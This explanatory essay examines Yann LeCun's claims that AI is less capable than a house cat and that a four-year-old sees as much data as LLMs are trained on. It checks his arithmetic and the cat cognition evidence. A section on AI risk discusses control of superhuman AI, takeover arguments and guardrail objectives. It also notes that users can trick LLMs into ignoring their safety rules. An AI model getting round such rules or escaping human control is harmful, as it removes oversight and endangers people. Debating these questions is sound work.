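# Yann LeCun's comparisons of AI with a house cat and a four-year-old child

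## Who LeCun is, how language models learn, and Moravec's paradox

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he founded when he left Meta. Since at least 2024 he has argued that today's AI lacks abilities a house cat has. He has also argued that a four-year-old child has taken in at least as much data through sight as the largest language models have from text. He concludes from these comparisons that language models will not lead to human-level AI and that fears of losing control of AI are premature. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was no more worried in October 2026.

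LeCun became known for the convolutional neural network, which he built in the late 1980s. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and the convolutional kind applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. Phone cameras, medical scanners and driver-assistance systems still use the design, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. After about twelve years at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. By his own account, Meta had spent that year trying to catch up with its rivals' language models because it believed that scale alone would produce human-level AI, and he disagreed. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion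 in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its success depends on his claim that language models are a dead end, though he was making that claim well before the company existed.

### How a language model learns

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to make it useful. The text reaches the network as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. LeCun counts each token as two or three bytes of data.

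LeCun describes the training in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview. Developers take a passage, hide a word, and adjust the network to better predict it from the words to its left. The network cannot predict the next word exactly, so it outputs a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. To write, the system picks a token, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. LeCun calls this autoregressive prediction.

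Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its own input. LeCun had advocated it for years, but he did not expect it to succeed with text first. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he recalls hoping that a network trained to predict video would learn on its own that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

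The further training uses human judgement, or a substitute for it. Experts write answers for the model to imitate. People also rate the model's own outputs, and developers adjust it to favour the kind that score well. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can replace the human rater by running or checking it. LeCun objects that there are infinitely many possible questions, so developers will always leave a long tail of them uncovered, and a model that had seemed brilliant can fail on something basic there.

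He also has a mathematical objection to generating text one token at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer n tokens long then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that no later token can repair an earlier mistake, which does not hold for a model that checks and revises its work. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun distinguishes a "pure" LLM from systems in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and another network picks the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search. So his claim that LLMs cannot plan does not cover everything people call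 an LLM.

### World models and JEPA

LeCun instead wants a system with a world model, an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. The state only needs to include what is relevant to the action. The system can then plan by trying out sequences of actions inside the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The Harvard slides use the example of a trip from LeCun's office at NYU to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. A lower level breaks "get to the airport" into going down to the street and finding a taxi, and further levels would add more detail. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

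LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to get a world model by training systems on video the way LLMs are trained on text, and he calls the result a complete failure. He says a model can score every possible next word but not every possible next video frame. A vocabulary might have a hundred thousand tokens, whereas a picture of ten by ten black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Much of a real frame is also impossible to predict. When a camera pans across a room, for example, the earlier footage doesn't determine the texture of the carpet about to come into view.

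LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is meant to avoid this problem. It turns camera footage into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details. The difficulty is stopping the network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction trivially easy but useless.

### Moravec's paradox

LeCun connects the gap between verbal and physical skill with Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but very hard and perhaps impossible to get them to match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving about.

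Moravec gives the history behind this in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By the early 1970s, some programs could reason about as well as college freshmen. Laboratories at MIT and Stanford then attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, but the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but the only robots that could move the pieces were unreliable. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

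Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms people are not very good at it. They don't notice this because seeing and walking seem easy when everyone does them well, and because until recently there were no other reasoners to compare themselves with.

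Moravec thought the gap was temporary and expected computer hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. He forecast that in the 2020s a robot would use a "software world-modeler" to rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it, an idea close to LeCun's.

On his slides, LeCun puts the paradox more briefly: what is easy for humans is difficult for AI, "and vice versa". His version covers every task, whereas Moravec compared particular kinds of skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun has since co-written, uses the paradox to argue that human intelligence is not general at all. According to the paper, people are good at what survival demanded, and even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

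### Is the paradox a general law?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. To test it, he writes, one would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then plot one rating against the other. Nobody has done this. Researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking of tasks that people in their field find interesting. They leave out the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

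That omission is enough to create the pattern. If there were just four tasks, one in each corner of the plot, the correlation between human and machine difficulty would be zero. Without the task that is easy for both and the one that is hard for both, the correlation would be −1.

An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes the same objection in psychological terms, arguing that people judge how common a pattern is by the examples that come to mind. It also distinguishes what Moravec probably meant, a claim about how much computation different skills require, from how people use the term now. The objection seems to me much stronger against the current usage than against Moravec's claim.

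The record supports Moravec on the particular skills he named. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person could until the 2010s.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks, but such programs reason well only in closed settings with fully specified rules. Reasoning in open-ended situations takes common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy for machines. He does not trust the paradox as a forecast either. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely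 worked out before *Mind Children* appeared. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume otherwise.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, had published a qualified defence of Moravec's paradox a year earlier that addresses some of Narayanan's points. Erdil grants that a skill's age alone explains too little, since basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. For a skill to be hard for AI, he adds, it must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Where selection has been strong for a long time, people end up with similar ability, so a wide gap between the median person and the best suggests a skill that evolution has barely refined. He expects AI to take over those skills sooner. He predicted that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract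 parts of mathematics and research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

Erdil calls this picture speculative, but unlike the slogan, it yields predictions that could turn out wrong. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies a similar measure of human variation to the US labour market, along with measures of how much data a task provides and how much of the task people know how to do but can't explain. Neither work includes the plot that Narayanan describes, and the paradox remains untested as a general law.

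Erdil also amends Moravec's account of what we inherit from evolution. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify each connection. Evolution could have shaped the brain's layout, basic instincts and way of learning, but most of the detail has to come from experience within a lifetime. This brings the paradox closer to LeCun's interest in how animals and children learn.

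### The cat, the ten-year-old and the seventeen-year-old

LeCun listed his three standard examples on his Harvard slides of 28 March 2024, under the heading "We are missing something really big!" Any house cat can plan complex actions. Any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, which no robot could do. Any seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, but there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions. LeCun was still using the cat and the ten-year-old in Paris in July 2026.

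With the cat comparison, LeCun claims that no current AI system understands the physical world and plans its actions there as well as an ordinary house cat does. The four-year-old appears on the next slide, with a calculation. LeCun claims that a child of that age has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have from text, and that most of what people know comes from that kind of experience and not from language. He put the child's data at fifty times the LLMs' on the 2024 slide, and at about the same amount by 2026.

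## Whether AI is less capable than a house cat

### How the claim has changed

LeCun has mostly used the cat comparison to answer people who fear AI. In June 2023 he was already calling fears for humanity's survival "preposterous", as Kahn reports in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (2023). An early version of the comparison, which Citi Newsroom quotes from CNBC, also included dogs. LeCun said AI could pass the bar exam but not load a dishwasher, so it was missing something that even "dog-level or cat-level" intelligence requires.

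In Dubai in February 2024, LeCun said that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, each with about 2,000 connections (synapses). He treated a synapse as the equivalent of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in an LLM, which gives a total of 1.6 trillion. climateerinvest's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), which reposts an Observer article, compares this with the rumoured design of OpenAI's GPT-4, which has eight networks of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. If the rumour is right, GPT-4 was already about as big as a cat's brain on LeCun's figures, although nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is really equivalent to. This suggests that LLMs lacked something other than size.

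The best-known version came that May. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned and wrote that people urgently needed to figure out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine "smarter than a house cat". In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes both remarks and lists four things he said cats have and the leading AI models lack: a model of how the physical world works, persistent memory, "some reasoning ability" and the capacity to plan.

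In a July 2026 post, LeCun compared the cat with robots rather than with AI systems in general, and in Paris he gave the lack of domestic robots as evidence that machines can't match a cat. He had made the robot comparison before, in his Harvard slides of March 2024, which described the feats of cats and dogs and added that robots' intelligence "doesn't come anywhere close". He has not dropped the broader comparison, though the list of things he says LLMs cannot do has narrowed. In February 2026 he told an audience in India that even the most sophisticated LLMs could not match a cat's intelligence, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

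### A model of the physical world

Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Psychologists divide its development in infants into six stages. At stage 4, a child can find a toy after watching someone hide it. At stage 5, the child can follow a toy that someone moves between several hiding places in plain view. At stage 6, which children reach between 18 and 24 months, the child can find a toy that someone moved while it was hidden, for example inside a closed container.

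Adult cats reliably reach stage 5. The review *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* concludes that cats easily solve the visible tests and mostly fail the secret ones, though they have passed versions that resemble real hunting. Critics reply that cats could have passed those versions by learning a simple association.

In *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025) tested 18 cats in their own homes. The owner or a researcher put the cat's favourite toy into one of two cardboard boxes while the cat watched, then gave the cat 60 seconds to find it. The cats found the toy in only 16 of 36 trials, but in 15 of the others they didn't try. When they did try, they looked in the correct box first 15 times out of 21, compared with the ten or eleven expected from guessing. The researchers blame a lack of motivation, a common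 problem in research on cats.

The researchers then tested for stage 6. The person hid the toy, held a folder in front of the boxes and appeared to swap them. The toy then came out of either the box the cat expected or the other one. Infants and dogs pay more attention to the surprising result, but the cats approached or touched the toy's box in 24 of 36 trials with the expected result and in 11 of 36 with the surprising one. The cats could evidently tell the two results apart, but the researchers could not say why the cats preferred the expected one.

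Cats seem to do better with sound. According to *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, they can track an unseen owner's location from the owner's voice.

AI researchers give similar tests to video models. LeCun said in Paris that his company's models already notice when something impossible happens on screen, The Next Web reports. The cats' puzzling result came from roughly the same test, so these experiments don't put cats clearly ahead. But they capture only a small part of what a cat knows about the physical world, and noticing an impossible event in a video is much easier than crossing a cluttered room. LeCun complains that LLMs hold a great deal of knowledge from text, images and video but have no reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, according to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*.

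### Persistent memory

LeCun uses "persistent memory" to mean memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Laboratory tests on cats usually measure much shorter-term memory. In *Cats show an unexpected pattern of response to human ostensive cues*, 38 pet cats watched a person hide food five times behind one of two screens, in the order A, A, B, B, A. After each hiding, the cat could fetch the food. The experiment tested whether cats would go back to A once the food had moved to B. Forman and colleagues report that cats passed when a stranger called their attention to the hiding but not when their owner did.

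Their experiment contains better evidence of long-term memory, though they were not looking for it. Cats approached or touched the toy's box about half as often when a stranger was handling it as when their owner was. The cats could only treat the two people differently if they remembered their owner.

An LLM's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so the network keeps nothing from a conversation. Developers get around this by saving notes that the model can read later, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun's claim about memory is out of date if written notes count. But his comparison still identifies a real difference in learning physical skills, which notes preserve less well than facts. A cat that misjudges a jump can adjust its next one, and the practice changes its brain.

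### Reasoning

Two experiments on whether cats understand cause and effect had conflicting results. MRCVSonline describes one from 2016, in which an experimenter shook a container in front of each of 30 cats and then turned it over. An electromagnet controlled whether the container rattled and whether an object fell out. Two of the four combinations obeyed the laws of physics (a rattle and then an object, or silence and then nothing), and the other two did not. The cats paid more attention to the containers that rattled, apparently expecting something to fall out. Great apes have failed similar tests, according to Plus' *Can cats do logic*.

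*Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding* (Whitt, Douglas and Osthaus, 2009) describes the other experiment, in which 15 cats had to pull a string to reach a treat. All of them succeeded when there was one string. When there were two and only one had food on the end, no cat consistently chose the right one, according to Discover Magazine's summary, *Domestic cats do not show causal understanding in a string-pulling task*. Cats may reason better about sounds because they hunt by ear. Either way, the results fit the description "some reasoning ability", which is a low standard.

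LeCun's view of what LLMs can do here has changed a good deal. On one of his Harvard slides, he lists "Reasoning, planning, math" and using tools such as calculators and search engines as things they are not good at. In Dubai he said that LLMs "can't really invent anything, at least today". In the Wall Street Journal interview he said they only seem to reason, because they have memorised so much.

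On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI.

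Six days after the Unique Games proof, LeCun said in Seoul that the LLM approach excels at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that LLMs do well at coding and maths because reasoning in those fields works by manipulating symbols. He said that common sense and everyday planning will remain out of LLMs' reach.

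The explanation is reasonable, but it revises his position, because his slide made no exception for maths. "Predictable" is also an odd word for a proof that specialists had failed to find for more than twenty years. He could answer that the systems behind these results are not what he calls "pure" LLMs. That would defend his criticism of one way of generating text, but not the claim that AI systems in general reason less well than a cat.

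### Planning, and the robots of 2026

The Harvard slides give no source for the statement that any house cat can plan complex actions, and the experiments offer little support for it. Before their main study, Forman and colleagues put a transparent barrier between three cats and the boxes. The cats walked straight up to it and sat down instead of going around. Other researchers have also found that cats often fail such tests. Pulling a string takes one step, and none of the experiments above requires a cat to work out a long sequence. Evidence of planning has to come mostly from watching cats hunt and climb, where it is hard to tell a plan from instinct and quick reactions.

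AI agents plan well enough to complete long programming jobs. LeCun objects that they don't predict the results of their actions, which matters most when a mistake breaks something physical. Robots are therefore the fairest test of his claim, and they improved quickly in 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun had said in July that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals, such as video and industrial sensors.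 The result does not refute him, because the test used a simulator rather than real sensors, but it does show that an LLM can be of some use in controlling a simulated robot.

Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, also favours a mixture of methods. He proposed in Seoul that factory robots should combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, a type of network that turns images and instructions directly into movements. Garrido cited research in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, according to 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. The three success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

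A production line is also an easy environment for a robot, because people have arranged for similar parts to arrive in similar ways and can step in when something goes wrong. A cat in an unfamiliar house has to find its way around, judge whether a shelf will hold it, land safely and chase things that are trying to escape. It has to do this without instructions and may get only one chance. Neither robot test measures these abilities. Both measure handling objects on command, which a cat cannot do, so a robot could score 100% on both without showing that it can do what a cat does. LeCun's claim about robots remains sound, and a fair test would need to put the robot in an unfamiliar place and let it act without human help.

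### From the cat to AI risk

LeCun's reply to Leike leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody has built or designed an AI system as intelligent as a house cat.
2. Only a system much more intelligent than people could escape their control.
3. Engineers cannot usefully work on controlling a machine until they have some idea of how it will work.
4. So work on controlling such systems is not urgent, and fears of losing control are premature.

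The argument depends on ranking intelligence on a single scale, with cats well below people and AI below cats. Ege Erdil forecasts that AI will take over software engineering and abstract research before car repair. If he is right, abilities will arrive unevenly, and an AI could outperform people at dangerous work while still being unable to climb a bookcase. This is harder for LeCun to dismiss because he co-wrote a paper with Goldfeder and Wyder arguing that even human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills. If so, the meaning of "smarter than a house cat" depends on which skills are compared.

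LeCun said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also quotes him calling an AI takeover science fiction. He said that outside maths and software, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. But software is a large exception, since it runs banks, hospitals and power grids.

AI can also cause harm without a cat's skills. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* distinguishes what people might do with AI, such as making dangerous chemicals, from what a superior AI might do to people. Only the second depends on AI becoming superior. One reader commented under the Slashdot summary of LeCun's interview that "It doesn't take intelligence to be destructive." By October 2026 there were real cases, including AI-related cyberattacks on South Korea's financial industry.

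LeCun blamed those attacks on companies that lacked security expertise and on flaws in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to limit what software can do. He expects AI to favour defenders eventually, because they have more resources and can share information openly, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He may be right about the causes, but his answer now relies on good engineering rather than on AI being less capable than a cat. He also accepted that users can trick LLMs into ignoring their safety rules and that further training alone cannot fully prevent it. He had put this more strongly in his 2024 slides, writing that LLMs "are not controllable". If so, their safety depends heavily on the limits of their abilities, and those limits are shrinking as LLMs improve.

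Leike argued that if controlling very capable AI is difficult, researchers need to start before it exists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI raised a related concern in 2026 when they called for slower development. In his 2024 post, LeCun compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling jet airliners. In Seoul he added that AI evolves gradually, in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He said that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

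Progress in a single field can be abrupt, even though progress across all fields may well be gradual. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved within six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. Robotics may not advance as abruptly, because a robot has to practise in the physical world or in an imperfect simulation of it. Still, slow progress in a field so far is weak evidence that there will be much warning before it speeds up.

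LeCun's research also counts against the idea that safety work must wait for a design. In his Harvard slides, two months before he replied to Leike, he proposed a way to control machines that did not yet exist. The machine would use its world model to plan, and fixed "guardrail" objectives would penalise any plan that led to harm. This could work only if the model predicted the harm and the objectives described it correctly. Engineers would need to solve both of these difficult research problems before giving such a machine much power.

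LeCun also argues that people seek to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. Machines will want to dominate, he said in India, only "if we hardwire it into them". If he is right, even a very intelligent machine need not want power, and the cat comparison is unnecessary. Otherwise, the comparison is reassuring only until someone builds a more capable machine. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has said he hopes LeCun is right but wants governments involved, because he doesn't think protecting the public should be left to competition and the profit motive alone.

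## The arithmetic of the four-year-old comparison

### The 2024 version

LeCun was already showing the four-year-old calculation at the University of Washington on 24 January 2024, two months before his Harvard lecture. For the text, he assumed 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes (20 terabytes). He also calculated that someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read it all. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, which take 30 billion minutes to read at that speed.

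LeCun assumed that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, an average of 11 hours a day and a total of 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million optic nerve fibres. If each of the two million fibres carries ten bytes a second, the child receives 20 megabytes a second and has taken in 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. This is nearly 58 times as much as the text, a ratio LeCun rounded to "50 times". At Harvard, he added that a child overtakes the LLM within 300 hours. On his figures it takes 278 hours, which a baby would reach in the first weeks of life.

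The multiplication is correct, so the accuracy of the result depends on the numbers that went into it. Ten trillion tokens was more than the LLMs of the time were usually trained on. Another slide in the same two lectures gives their usual training data as one to two trillion tokens, and with two trillion the child would have received 288 times as much data as the LLM. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a data scientist's notes on LeCun's argument, describes ten trillion tokens as nearly all the good public text on the internet. LeCun may have been counting the text that developers could collect rather than the text they were using.

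LeCun's figure for the optic nerve was much weaker than his figures for text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a 2024 forum post that checked his numbers, found the token count and reading time reasonable but cited an estimate of 8.75 million bits a second for each optic nerve. At eight bits to a byte, two eyes would carry about 2 megabytes a second, roughly a tenth of what LeCun had assumed.

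### The version LeCun has used since 2025

By September 2025 LeCun was using the lower figure himself. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), his slides for a seminar at NYU, he also used a higher figure for the amount of text. He repeated the new numbers in April 2026 in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University.

| | 2024 version | Version since 2025 |
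|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Text, in bytes** | **2 × 10¹³** | **9 × 10¹³** |
| Child's waking seconds | 5.76 × 10⁷ | 5.76 × 10⁷ |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| **Child's data, in bytes** | **1.15 × 10¹⁵** | **1.15 × 10¹⁴** |
| **Child's data divided by text** | **58** | **1.3** |

LeCun's figure for the text grew 4.5-fold because he tripled the number of tokens and increased the size of each by half. His figure for the child's data fell tenfold. Together the changes cut the ratio of the child's data to the text by a factor of 45, from 58 to 1.3. The new text figure alone would have cut it to 13, and the new nerve figure alone to 6.

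Neither set of slides explains the changes. The changes to the text figures are easy to explain. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, written partly in response to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, lists training sets of about 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open models. The extra byte also makes sense if LeCun was counting the space needed to store each token's number in the vocabulary, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens and many vocabularies are now larger.

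Both sets of slides conclude that "A four year-old child has seen more data than an LLM". On the new figures, the child has seen 28% more, and passes the LLM's total after 12,500 waking hours, shortly after turning three. But small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Ordinary English text takes about four bytes per token, at one byte per character, which would bring 30 trillion tokens to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes and put the LLM slightly ahead. A training set of 40 trillion tokens at LeCun's three bytes per token comes to the same total. According to The Next Web, he said in Paris in July 2026 that the child had taken in about as much data as the text contains, which his figures support better than the slides' conclusion.

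The new version has also caused some confusion. The NYU slide gives the reading time as 450,000 years at 12 hours a day, but 450,000 years is the result for eight hours a day. The Brown slide correctly gives 400,000 years at nine hours a day. The Decoder combines the old rate of 20 megabytes a second with the new total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, although that total implies about 2 megabytes a second. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun as saying that the optic nerve carries "about one megabyte per second, give or take". That is correct for one eye on his new figures, but the comparison needs both eyes, since the data from one would come to only about two-thirds as much as the text.

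### How much an optic nerve carries

The best evidence on the optic nerve comes from Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They used electrodes to record from ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve, in guinea pig retinas. As they recorded, they showed the retinas short films that imitated what a moving eye sees in nature, including sudden jumps of gaze, scenery flowing past and moving objects.

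The researchers played each film 60 to 100 times, which let them separate signal from noise. A cell's firing pattern carries information about the film if it recurs whenever a particular moment is shown, and any variation between showings is noise. Subtracting this noise from the total variation in the cell's firing gives its information rate in bits per second.

The seven types of cell the researchers studied averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second. They then estimated how many cells of each type a guinea pig's eye has, and concluded that its roughly 100,000 optic nerve fibres carry about 875,000 bits a second in total. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send roughly 10 million bits a second, about the speed of an early Ethernet connection.

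These results contradict LeCun's 2024 figure of ten bytes (80 bits) per fibre per second and support the one byte he uses now. The guinea-pig average is 8.75 bits, or 1.1 bytes. Koch and colleagues also calculated how much each type of cell could carry at its usual firing rate if its signal had no noise and no repetition. Even the fastest types reached only about 40 bits a second, half of what LeCun had assumed for every fibre. He may have confused bits with bytes, since 10 million bits spread over a million fibres is ten bits each, but he has not said where the ten-byte figure came from.

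The human figure is still an extrapolation. It assumes that our fibres carry about as much information as a guinea pig's, and it adds them up as if each sent an independent message. The researchers point out that the messages are partly correlated, because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene. The two eyes also see much of the same scene. Both overlaps make the true amount of information lower than the sum.

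### Raw bytes and information content

In the 2024 interview on his podcast, Lex Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more information than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that the environment is much richer than anything language can express. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how much information a byte of vision holds compared with a byte of text.

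LeCun's slides count bytes, but Digital Watch quotes him describing the result as a child getting "as much information through vision as the biggest LLMs". A data stream's information content is the number of bits that remain after compressing it as far as possible. Compression removes redundancy, which is the part of the stream that is predictable from the rest. When a camera films an empty room, for example, each frame is almost identical to the one before and adds little information.

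Text is redundant too. A reader can often guess the next letter of an English word, and the LessWrong post assumes that each character adds only about one bit of new information. A four-character token then contains about 4 bits of information, though it takes up 16 bits when stored as two bytes. It is therefore unfair to compress only the child's data. LeCun's current version comes close to doing this, though probably not on purpose. His figure of one byte per fibre matches a measurement that already excludes noise and much of the repetition within each fibre's signal, while his text figure is for raw storage.

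The post, which credits Byrnes with pointing out the guinea-pig study, redoes the comparison for a 12-year-old, measuring the training data by both raw storage and information content. It assumes that each fibre carries ten bits a second and that the second eye adds only 20% to the first because the two views overlap so much. This gives 1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds. A training set of 40 trillion tokens is 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits in storage and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in information content. The child's total is therefore about 4 times the training set's raw storage and about 15 times its information content.

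LeCun's claim is about a four-year-old, who has been awake for much less time. With LeCun's figure of 5.76 × 10⁷ waking seconds, the same method gives 6.9 × 10¹⁴ bits of vision, which is 1.1 times the size of the stored text and 4.3 times its information content.

The ratio of 4.3 is probably too high, because the method compresses the text far more than the vision. A child sees the same kitchen and the same faces thousands of times, and the eyes send them to the brain again each time. The post acknowledges that its estimate leaves in this longer-term redundancy. If ideal compression could shrink the eyes' output by more than a factor of 4.3, the text would contain more information than the child had seen. The 2024 check, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, guessed that the true information content of vision is orders of magnitude below the raw figure. A further hundredfold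 reduction would put the text ahead by a factor of 23. However, vision is also full of detail that no compressor can predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and all of it counts as information. Nobody can say which side has more without measuring how far the nerve's signals can be compressed.

LeCun has a reply that doesn't depend on the child coming out ahead in this count. According to Le, he accepts that video is more redundant than text but says that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A system can learn to predict a hidden part of its input only if the visible part contains clues to it. Perfectly compressed data looks random, so no part of it can be predicted from the rest. This is a good reason not to use information content to measure how much a learner can learn. But raw bytes are no better, since a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would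 receive as many of them as one who explored a house, by the calculation on LeCun's slide.

### Where to measure the child's data

The total also depends on where between the eye and the brain one measures it. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared the rate at which the senses gather data with the rate at which people act on it. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarises their calculation. One eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail. Each produces about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second. The rate for human behaviour is about 10 bits a second, which Zheng and Meister calculated by averaging the rates for activities such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube.

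*The restless brain*, a review of brain activity, estimates the rate at several points in between. It puts the retina's output at 10⁶ bits a second, about a tenth of what the guinea-pig study implies for one human eye. The table below multiplies each rate by LeCun's 5.76 × 10⁷ waking seconds and compares the total with his current figure for text, 9 × 10¹³ bytes.

| Where the data is measured | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Compared with the text |
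|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 800 times as much |
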